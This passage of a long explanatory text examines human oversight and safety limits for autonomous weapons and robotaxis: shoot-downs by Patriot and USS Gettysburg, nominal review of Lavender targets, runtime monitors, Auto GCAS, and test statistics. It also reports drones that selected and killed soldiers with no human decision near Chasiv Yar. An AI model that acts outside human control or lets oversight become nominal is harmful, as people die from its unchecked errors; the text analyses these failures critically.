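6. The Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado three minutes after the computer had classified it, by The Cove's account. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died.

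The crew had the authority to refuse and could safely have held fire if they had known the jet was friendly, but they lacked independent information. The missile symbol came from the computer. The lack of an IFF response seemed to confirm it, but was caused by a fault in the jet. The crew could not use either signal to judge whether the computer's criteria were sound.

The UK Ministry of Defence lists the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's isolation among the contributory factors. According to the copy of the board of inquiry's findings in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The board also noted that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.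 Tighter criteria would have helped even a crew that trusted the computer completely.

In the second shoot-down, of a US Navy F/A-18, the crew had the authority and the means to stop the battery from firing. But the operator who switched it from standby to "ready" apparently did not realise that it would then fire by itself.

In the Tornado case the Patriot crew decided to launch, and in the F/A-18 case the crew had in effect only a veto. Neither arrangement prevented the accident. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defence. He criticises the Army for automating the Patriot with too little thought for the people who would supervise it, and for training them with routine drills. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

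Better training has limits too. An expert crew might have wondered why a lone missile was following a route that returning jets used. But they would still have had about a minute to decide, with no IFF reply and no link to headquarters. If the track had been a real missile, they could have been killed by hesitating.

### USS Gettysburg

More than 20 years later, a US warship made a similar mistake. Just before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed another by about 100 feet.

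The crew of the USS Gettysburg had lost several sources of information at once. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a landing helicopter forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, an early-warning aircraft had radar trouble, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system malfunctioned. The watch was also changing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the people on duty did not know IFF was failing, although it had failed repeatedly. The datalink that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets had also been unreliable.

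The returning jets therefore appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the crew thought all the friendly jets had already landed. The crew concluded that the unknown objects were missiles.

An object's failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is much stronger evidence of a threat when the IFF system works than when it is faulty. Suppose nine friendly jets approach a ship for every missile, and a working system fails to get an answer from 1% of the jets. Only about 8% of the objects that don't answer are jets. If a fault makes the system miss half of the jets, that share rises to 82%. The symbol on the screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will greatly overestimate the chance that a silent object is a missile.

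Voice radio offered another way to catch the error. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over one circuit. The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but did not do so until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The second missile was in the air within about a minute of the first, so only a very fast reaction could have stopped it.

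Investigators found that the commanding officer of the *Gettysburg* had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose reports, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that night's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think a colleague is making a mistake.

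The British found that the Patriot's computer had wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas the Navy found that the *Gettysburg*'s system had left the jets unidentified and people had mislabelled them. The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman’s Deployment Citing Human Errors* says investigators thought the crew relied too much on technology and too little on judgement. That criticism is partly fair, because the crew trusted a broken IFF system, but their own expectations also misled them.

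A more autonomous ship would not necessarily have done better with the same faulty data, and it might have done worse if its designers had programmed it to treat anything that didn't answer a query as hostile. The most direct remedy was to repair the equipment and tell the crew when it failed. The Navy found the IFF software problem on other ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system since the accident.

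### When approval is nominal

People can also keep the final decision while software shapes most of what they know about it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that, early in the Gaza war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each suspected militant picked out by an AI system called Lavender, mainly checking that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's finding that staff often served as a "rubber stamp", even though evidence suggested the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

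If that account is right, the check could catch very few mistakes. In a list of 1,000 names with 100 errors, it would remove the women and leave nearly every man the software had wrongly marked. The magazine relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the army has said its analysts verify targets independently. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. In that case, commanders made the main decision about errors before anyone reviewed individual names, and giving each reviewer more time would have made less difference.

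Averages can make reviews look shorter than they were. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 US strikes on Iran in 24 hours left about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be true if one team had reviewed the targets one at a time. Ten teams dividing the targets would have had more than 14 minutes for each, and planners may have reviewed many of them before the war began.

More time also does not help a reviewer whose information is wrong. On the first day of that war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that outdated data in the US military's targeting system was the likely cause, though the system's exact role is still in question. A reviewer who saw only that data would have had no reason to object.

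In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an "entirely false" intelligence report. An analyst using AI had misidentified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war", according to Keating.

Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, and it may be. But CNN does not explain how the analyst used the AI, so the analyst may have asked a bad question or ignored a warning. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some officers have always passed on claims without explaining how uncertain they are. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. The commanders who received the report had the authority to refuse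 and, unlike the Patriot crew, were not under attack. Somebody found the error before anyone boarded the ship, but military planes were already in the air.

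## Limits built into the machine

A supervisor often has too little time or information to catch an error, so designers and commanders also set limits on a machine before they switch it on. They can give it an easier task or add software that blocks dangerous actions while it runs.

### Restricting the task

Militaries have traditionally restricted autonomous weapons tightly. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey that found 49 existing systems that could select and attack targets without human intervention. By the ICRC's account, these weapons mainly protected ships, bases and territory from incoming projectiles. They attacked objects rather than people, most could not move around, and crews usually used the autonomous mode only for limited periods.

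| Limit | Failure it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Small area | Errors far from the place that people checked | Targets and passengers outside the area |
| Short operating time | Acting on old knowledge of the area | Waiting for a target that hides |
| Low speed | Hitting something detected late | Longer journeys, and drones that are easier to shoot down |
| Few target types | Attacking objects of other kinds | Any use against other or redesigned targets |
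| No places with civilians | Harm to civilians when the software errs | Any use in towns, where much of the fighting happens |

Confining a weapon to a smaller area reduces the number of objects its software could confuse with a target. Suppose a weapon wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 1,000, over countryside with 20 such vehicles per square kilometre. Within 1 km of a chosen point, it examines about 63 of them, and the chance of a false alarm is about 6%. Within 5 km, it examines about 1,570 and raises 1.6 false alarms on average. The limit works only if the weapon's position reading is accurate. Spoofed satellite signals can lead a drone across the boundary while its software still calculates a position inside it.

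Limits on how long a weapon can search matter because people move. If a commander has just seen that nobody is within 2 km of a target, a person on foot would take about 24 minutes to reach it, but a car at 60 km/h would take two. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so it could still be searching long after such a check is out of date.

Speed limits make a car safer by shortening its stopping distance. With the braking assumed in the earlier robotaxi examples, a car needs about 14 m to stop from 25 mph and 75 m from 65 mph. A cap of 15 mph would make the car safer around children than a cap of 25 mph, but a five-mile trip would take 20 minutes instead of 12. A car moving at 15 mph on a freeway would also be a hazard.

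A recent Ukrainian interceptor is built to destroy one narrow type of target, the Shahed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes how an operator picks a target from a live display, after which the interceptor recognises the Shahed and homes in without further help. Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights since 2022, so there are few civilian aircraft it could hit by mistake. Ukraine's defence minister says the system automates 95% of the interception, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions*, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software is right.

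Restricting a weapon to a narrow target type doesn't by itself make its effects predictable. The ICRC gives the example of a landmine that goes off whenever, and only when, something heavy enough presses on it. Nobody can predict whether that will be a soldier or a child. Similarly, a drone that attacks only one type of radar may work perfectly, but its user still doesn't know which radar it will find or who will be nearby. Limits on the area and time in which the weapon operates reduce that uncertainty.

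Keeping a machine away from civilians makes its errors less harmful, even though it doesn't make the software more accurate. California's freeway ban on Waymo similarly removes the cars from the setting where they kept failing. For weapons, such exclusions depend on up-to-date maps; outdated data probably led to the strike on the Minab school. An enemy can also shelter in the excluded places. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

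Many of these limits are only software settings. The ICRC notes that an upgrade could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one, and an army under pressure could widen a search area just as easily. That is one reason some governments want to make such limits law.

### Checking each action as it happens

A runtime monitor is a separate check that can block or replace the main system's action during operation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the general design, which works like this in its simplest form:

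1. The main controller proposes an action. The controller can be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot.
2. A simpler program, the checker, predicts where the machine will be a moment later if it takes that action.
3. The checker calculates whether a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking, would still keep the machine out of danger from there.
4. If it would, the action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the fallback replaces it.
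5. The main controller takes over again when the machine is back in a safe state, or when some stricter condition holds.

The third step is needed because a failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling towards a wall at 100 mph from two feet away. It has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

In a case where braking can still prevent a collision, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), 25 m behind a stationary lorry. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it needs 23.6 m to stop. The main controller's next command would hold that speed for another tenth of a second, leaving 23.5 m, which is too short. The checker blocks the command and brakes at once, and the car stops about 1.4 m short of the lorry. A real monitor would use a larger margin.

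The checker did not need any information about how the main controller had produced its command to keep going. This makes the design attractive because nobody can fully verify a large neural network, but engineers can verify a short program that compares two distances, and they don't have to repeat the work each time they retrain the network. Some monitors make the smallest change that keeps the machine safe, instead of switching to a full emergency manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and see the monitor as an addition to it.

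The guarantee holds only as long as the checker's model matches the world. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the checker will still intervene 25 m from the lorry, and the car will hit it at about 9 m/s (21 mph). If the designers assumed a wet road at all times, the car would brake earlier than necessary on every dry day. And if the sensors miss the lorry altogether, the checker will not intervene.

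### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The runtime monitor with the best-known record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in which the main controller is a human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they have passed out, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on something else. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

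The system locates the jet with satellite navigation and inertial sensors. It uses a stored terrain map to build a profile of the highest points ahead. It constantly recalculates the path the jet would follow in a recovery, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explains. When that path is about to touch the profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last instant, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The pilot can override it.

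In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of that fall, the jet would have dropped 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds. The instructor had noticed the danger early but could not move the student's controls.

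Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons, says the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure on 103 test flights during development. That is impressive but not conclusive, since a system that failed once in 1,000 pull-ups would still have a 19% chance of passing the test. Use in service supports the result. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, and parts of Lockheed Martin's were written in about 2019, so the true total may well be higher.

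The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from flying into the ground. If so, it could prevent about 73% of all F-16 pilot deaths. But this is the developer's own estimate, and a count of saves cannot confirm it, because such a count leaves out any crashes in which the system failed to act.

Auto GCAS only keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, and avoiding other aircraft takes a separate system. Some older F-16s could not receive it as a software update because their flight-control computers were analogue. The system also depends on its navigation data. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed near Kunsan in South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight instruments, as Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports.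 Such a failure would probably also disable Auto GCAS when a disoriented pilot badly needs it.

The ground is also unusually easy to avoid because it does not move, the Air Force has mapped it in advance, and it is never disguised as something else. A robotaxi's monitor needs pedestrians' positions, and if it gets them from the main software, it will miss anyone that software misses. Giving the monitor its own radar would help, unless fog or clutter defeats both systems.

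This is harder for weapons. A checker can enforce most of the restrictions in the table above by comparing a drone's position with a boundary, its flight time with a limit, and its aim point with a list of hospitals. But no simple formula can determine whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer. A checker for that would have to be another classifier, about as hard to verify as the one it was checking.

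### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A machine can also hold back when its sensor input is unlike its training data. The software first scores how unfamiliar each input is. The simplest method treats low classifier confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, on the theory that a strange object will not fit any class well. Other methods measure how far the network's internal values are from those the training images produced. If the score passes a threshold, the machine switches to a fallback or refers the decision to a person.

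Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested two such detectors on a classifier that had learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The unfamiliar pictures came from a different collection. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. The detector that used simple confidence let through 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 4.3% for an improved method.

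Later methods have done better still, but the test was fairly easy, and false alarms would matter more on a road. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar pictures, a camera taking ten pictures a second will trigger a false alarm every two seconds on average. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but that delays the reaction and does not help if the same harmless shadow causes all of them.

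Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show where the gaps in a system's knowledge can be. Consider a car built for Europe:

- A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. The designers never meant the car to handle it.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but appears in too few training pictures for the network to learn it.
- Another European sign may be in the training data and still go unlearned, because the developers chose settings that gave the best overall score.

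A detector has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign as unfamiliar, and it may flag the rare one. It will probably pass the unlearned sign, which looks just like the training data even though the network misclassifies it.

Detectors can also fail on inputs that look very strange to a person. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on pictures of objects such as dogs and lorries to estimate how probable a new picture was. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures like those they had trained on. A low-detail image can apparently score as ordinary even when its content is entirely new.

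Distribution shift is even harder to detect when the meaning of an object changes but it looks the same. If an army's white vans start to carry ammunition, no detector that works from appearance can notice the change. For changes in conditions, a direct measurement may be more dependable than a network's estimate of how familiar its input is. A light meter, for example, can detect nightfall.

### How sure the machine must be

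Even with a familiar input, the machine needs a rule for when to act. As explained earlier, acting does less harm on average than not acting when the probability of being right is above F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a wrong action and M is the harm of a missed one. If a commander judges that attacking a wrong object is 50 times as bad as missing a target, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

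The rule is only as good as the probability that goes into it. Take 100 objects to which the software gives a score of 99%, and count one missed target as one unit of harm:

| Real targets among the 100 | Harm from attacking all | Harm from attacking none |
|---|---|---|
| 99, as the score implies | 50 | 99 |
| 90, because the score is too high | 500 | 90 |

In both rows the score is above 98%, so the rule allows the attack. In the second row the attack does more than five times as much harm as holding fire, and the commander's very cautious threshold does not prevent it. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would help only if the wrong objects tended to score lower than the right ones, and they often don't under camouflage, decoys and other conditions new to the software.

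The score may also measure the wrong probability. A classifier can assign a 99% probability that an object is a pickup truck without estimating the chance that the truck is a lawful target. If 70% of such trucks in the area belong to fighters, that chance is about 69%, far below the threshold.

F also depends on where the attack happens. Attacking the wrong truck in an empty field may kill its driver, while attacking it beside a school may kill dozens of people. If F rises to 500 times M, the threshold becomes 99.8%. Even a machine that recognises trucks well cannot apply the rule properly unless it can estimate who is nearby.

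The formula also compares only two choices, acting now and not acting, but often the machine could wait and look again. A circling drone with fuel to spare can do that with little loss, and so can a robotaxi that slows down when its estimate about a pedestrian is uncertain. Waiting is worth it when another look is likely to change the decision and the delay does little harm.

### Safe fallbacks

A machine that abandons its planned action needs a fallback. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that the fallback end in a state the machine can maintain. Ground vehicles can stop, aeroplanes that cannot hover can circle, and spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Circling, however, is safe only until the fuel runs out.

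For a car, stopping is simple but not always safe. The ICRC warns about a self-driving car that stops immediately on a busy highway. A driver following 30 m behind at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 44 m before braking, and so hits the car in front even if both brake equally hard. Pulling on to the shoulder is better, but the software has to interpret the situation correctly, and Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman along the road while pulling over. A fallback that is harmless when one car uses it can also block a city's streets when hundreds use it at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

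An autonomous car therefore needs more than one fallback. If it loses a camera on a quiet street, it might stop at the kerb. On a freeway, it might continue slowly to the next exit if it can still navigate with its other sensors.

A small drone can hover, but that drains its battery. It can land, but that may leave an unexploded charge where a farmer or a child will find it, or let the enemy capture the drone. It can return to base if it knows the way, but the jamming that prompted the return may also have cut off satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a quadcopter, the Ghost Dragon, that navigates without satellite signals by matching its camera's view with stored satellite images. This method has the same weaknesses as the Zaporizhzhia drone's navigation.

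The most obvious fallback for an attacking weapon is to call off the attack. This usually means missing the target, though a drone carrying explosives still has to land or crash somewhere. Holding fire is a riskier fallback for a ship's gun defending against a missile, because the ship may sink. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that they always alert the operator before an attack, with enough time to intervene. That would deal with many of the problems of hurried supervision, but it cannot work when a missile is seconds away or a drone has lost its radio link.

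### When the radio link is gone

A drone that loses its link to its pilot can abort, finish an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen, or look for a target of its own. Aborting is the safest option for civilians, but it lets an enemy defeat the drone with a jammer. Finishing the attack preserves the pilot's choice of target, but the pilot can no longer call it off if a bus pulls up alongside. If the drone looks for its own target, jamming can trigger an autonomous attack, and the enemy partly determines when and where that happens.

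Ukrainian drones may have attacked people without a link to an operator as early as 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said ten drones in a "Terminator mode" had found and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, with no person involved in the final decision. His claim became public on 10 June 2026, and Ukraine has not confirmed it.

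Accounts differ on why the drones had no communications link. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says they "were cut off from their communications link", which sounds as if jamming had forced them to act alone. Small Wars Journal says the drones cut the link themselves. The most detailed account, RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, suggests that the loss of contact was planned. The developers had programmed the quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 km to the front in radio silence, a flight of about ten minutes. On arrival, the drones switched to autonomous mode and searched a defined area for anything belonging to the enemy.

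If that version is right, people chose the area and the time and decided beforehand to let software select the targets there, so the attack was not a fallback. The mission used several of the limits described above: a short flight, a bounded area and a place at the front where there were probably few civilians. But the target type, "any enemy object", was broad. It requires the software to tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, and RBC-Ukraine lists friendly fire and strikes on civilian objects among the serious risks of full autonomy.

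There is little evidence of what the drones did, since there was no live video or recording of the attack. Piloted reconnaissance drones later filmed a destroyed truck and the bodies of several soldiers, and the developers concluded from this footage that the test had worked. But artillery and other drones also kill people and destroy trucks at the front, so the footage does not establish what killed these soldiers or destroyed this truck. It also cannot show what the ten drones examined but did not attack, or where the ones that missed came down. Kokhanovskyy now runs a company developing interceptor drones, which gives him a commercial interest in a reputation for advanced autonomy.

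He describes the test as a single experiment that never led to wider use. Ukraine's government officially bans the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. The ban seems to cover the decision to strike rather than the steering, since Ukrainian commanders openly describe using drones with "last mile" guidance. A software update could give the same drones a search mode, and nobody on the ground could tell the difference until the drones lost their link to the operator.

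## Testing for conditions not yet met

Limits, monitors and fallbacks protect against the conditions that designers thought of. Testing is supposed to show whether they thought of enough. Tests can reveal faults, but passing them is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, particularly when failures are rare.

### What a clean record proves

If a machine fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 therefore gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%, so the machine may still fail almost once in every 100 uses. Auto GCAS's flight tests included 1,670 pull-ups without a failure, which puts the bound at about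 one in 560.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the machine. If 1% of a robotaxi's trips are in fog, 300 random trips include about three foggy ones. If all three are free of failures, they show only that the failure rate in fog is below 63%. (This figure comes from the full equation because 3/n is inaccurate with so few trials.) If the testers don't test in fog, their record contains no evidence about it.

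### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, by RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to road deaths. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

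That distance gives only an upper bound. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to wait for about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. The table applies the same formulas to the 2013 rates for injuries and crashes:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to match that rate | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
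| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that before releasing a self-driving car, companies cannot prove by test driving alone that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Safer cars take longer to test because the deaths researchers are counting happen less often.

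Waymo's fleet had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which almost matches the first figure for deaths. But the cars drove mostly on city streets, while the national death rate includes freeways and country roads. A single death would also raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. And the calculation treats all the miles as trials of one system, although Waymo changed its software many times during them.

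### Too many combinations

Complex surroundings multiply the number of tests needed. Suppose that six factors affect a car's performance: light, weather, road layout, traffic, pedestrian behaviour and the state of the sensors. If each has five levels, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Testing each one 300 times takes about 4.7 million runs. At ten minutes a run, this would take one test track 89 years of continuous use. In simple surroundings where only two of the factors vary, there are 25 combinations, and the same track could finish in 52 days.

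Testers often reduce the number of scenarios by choosing a set that covers every pair of levels, because many software faults appear whenever one or two particular conditions are present. A well-chosen set of 25 scenarios can do this for all six factors, but it includes only a fifth of the possible combinations of three levels. If a car fails only when a low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian behind a van coincide, the set has a one-in-five chance of including that combination. Covering every combination of three takes at least 125 scenarios.

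Testers can also favour scenarios that are common, have caused crashes before or would do great harm. This finds important faults sooner, but the share of tests failed no longer estimates the failure rate on the road. No selection method can vary a factor that nobody listed. Before the 2023 accident in San Francisco, a tester could easily have listed pedestrians who walk, run or stand still, and left out one whom another car throws into the robotaxi's path.

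### Simulation, test tracks and small fleets

A company can run thousands of simulations at once without endangering anyone, but a simulator contains only the effects its makers put into it. A simulator that models fog only by dimming lidar reflections, using the formula given earlier, leaves out the false reflections that Ikeda and colleagues measured. Software could therefore pass every foggy test in that simulator and still miss a car in real fog.

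In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated tests of a self-driving car with real ones. They simulated the car meeting a pedestrian who crosses its path, and searched for variations in which the car behaved unsafely. They then repeated some of the safe and unsafe cases on a Californian test track, with a real car and a dummy pedestrian. On the track, 93.3% of the runs that repeated safe cases were also safe, and 62.5% of those that repeated unsafe cases were also unsafe.

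The simulator was therefore useful for deciding what to try on the track, though it often exaggerated the danger. It matters more that about one in 15 of the supposedly safe runs was unsafe, because a company that relied on the simulator would not have repeated those runs with a real car. The experiment was small and covered one kind of encounter, so the percentages may not hold for other scenarios or for newer simulators.

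Tests on a closed course involve real brakes, glare and wet roads, but each run takes time to set up. A pedestrian dummy on a rail does not hesitate, look at the driver or turn back for a dropped toy, and it may reflect radar or heat differently from a person.

Staged deployment starts with a few cars, often with safety drivers, in a small area and good weather, and expands if the results are good. This exposes the software to real people while limiting the harm it can do. But it misses rare situations. If a fault appears on average once per million miles, a pilot fleet of 20 cars driving 20,000 miles a week has only an 18% chance of meeting it in ten weeks, although a full-sized fleet would soon meet it. Each new stage also adds conditions, such as snow or faster roads, that the earlier stages provide little evidence about.

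Waiting for stronger evidence can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that driverless cars might improve faster and save more lives overall if companies released them early. It adds that crashes caused by immature technology could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Meeting official vehicle standards doesn't show that an autonomous vehicle can drive safely either. In 2020 the US federal standards did not address automated driving systems. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) observed that an autonomous vehicle could comply with all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

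Since no single test is enough, some engineers combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case has to address. Developers who follow it state each claim, explain why it should hold, supply the evidence, and measure after release whether the claim still holds. Someone independent must assess the safety case. The standard does not prescribe a number of test miles or a particular sensor.

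For a robotaxi and school buses, one part of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car does not pass a school bus that has its signals on.
- **Argument:** it recognises the bus, it stays stopped, and nobody can wrongly instruct it to go.
- **Evidence:** separate tests of those three abilities, and a count of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

Laying out the argument exposes gaps. Waymo's 2025 school-bus repair, for example, dealt only with the second of those three abilities.

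A safety case can also end up merely justifying a decision already made. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. It therefore matters whether the assessor is truly independent and whether the developer pays attention to evidence against its claims.

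ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a breakdown. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that could lead a working system to behave dangerously. They judge the risk, change the design or restrict its use, and test again. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who watches a film instead of supervising the car.

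The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers can test known hazards directly. To find unknown ones, they need less scripted methods, such as long drives on varied roads and random variation in simulation. The aim is to make the sets of known and unknown hazardous scenarios both acceptably small.

Testers can roughly estimate how often unknown scenarios will turn up, even though they can't count them. In 1953 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a method that he credited largely to Alan Turing. Suppose testers sort 10,000 encounters into kinds, and 40 of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind they have never seen is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort the encounters. It also assumes that the surroundings stay the same,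 which is a poor assumption when an enemy can change them.

### Why weapons are harder to test

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon would attack fewer than one in 10,000 of the civilians it examines, testers need about 30,000 encounters in which it would attack none of them. They cannot point a live weapon at that many people, but they can disarm it and record what its software would have attacked, perhaps while flying it over one of their own cities. People in a peacetime city, however, do not run for shelter, carry the wounded or search through rubble. Actors can do those things, but they know the script and are not afraid.

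Realistic jamming is also hard to arrange. Even a weak jammer works over a long distance, so a trial may disrupt aircraft, ships and phones outside the test range. Testers need permission from the authorities that manage airspace and radio frequencies, and often have to use less power or a remote site. A desert range, however, has few of the buildings and bystanders that make the weapon's task difficult.

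Testers who play the enemy in a deception trial can build only the decoys they know about, but a real enemy can study captured weapons and keep trying until something works. A realistic trial may also reveal to foreign observers how the weapon responds to jamming or decoys. Armies can instead observe weapons in combat, as Ukraine's drone developers do, but they rarely get a record of the people and vehicles that the software correctly ignored.

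### Updates and systems that keep learning

A software update can undo the work of testing, as Waymo's release of August 2025 did for its cars' handling of school buses.

Developers look for side effects of a software update with regression tests, which repeat old scenarios on the new version. The overall score can rise even when the update introduces new failures. If the old version passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 992, the update may have corrected eight failures and introduced six. Retraining a neural network can cause new failures because the same weights affect its response to many inputs. Developers need to examine each new failure as well as the total, and to add scenarios they have not used to tune the software.

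Frequent software updates also mean that each version is driven relatively few miles. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every week, a week without a death gives an upper bound of 150 deaths per 100 million miles, about 140 times the human rate. A company can count miles from older versions only if it can argue that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. That is easier to argue for a small map correction than for a new prediction model.

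Most AI systems stay the same between updates, but a continual-learning system keeps adjusting itself in use. The opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire warns that a weapon with such a system could change until its certification no longer applies, because certification describes performance under stated conditions at one moment. An enemy could also use camouflage or electronic warfare to influence what the weapon learns. The article acknowledges that neither the Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar nor the Russian one in Zaporizhzhia is known to have learned in the field.

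Weapons that learn separately also diverge from one another. If an army sends out 100 of them and each adapts to a different part of the front, 300 trials of one without a failure are no longer evidence about the other 99. Testing them all to the same standard takes 30,000 trials, and the results start to go out of date as soon as the weapons return to use. It is more practical to collect data in the field, retrain the software elsewhere and test the new version before installing it. The enemy may have changed its camouflage by then, so armies will be tempted to shorten the tests.

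### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

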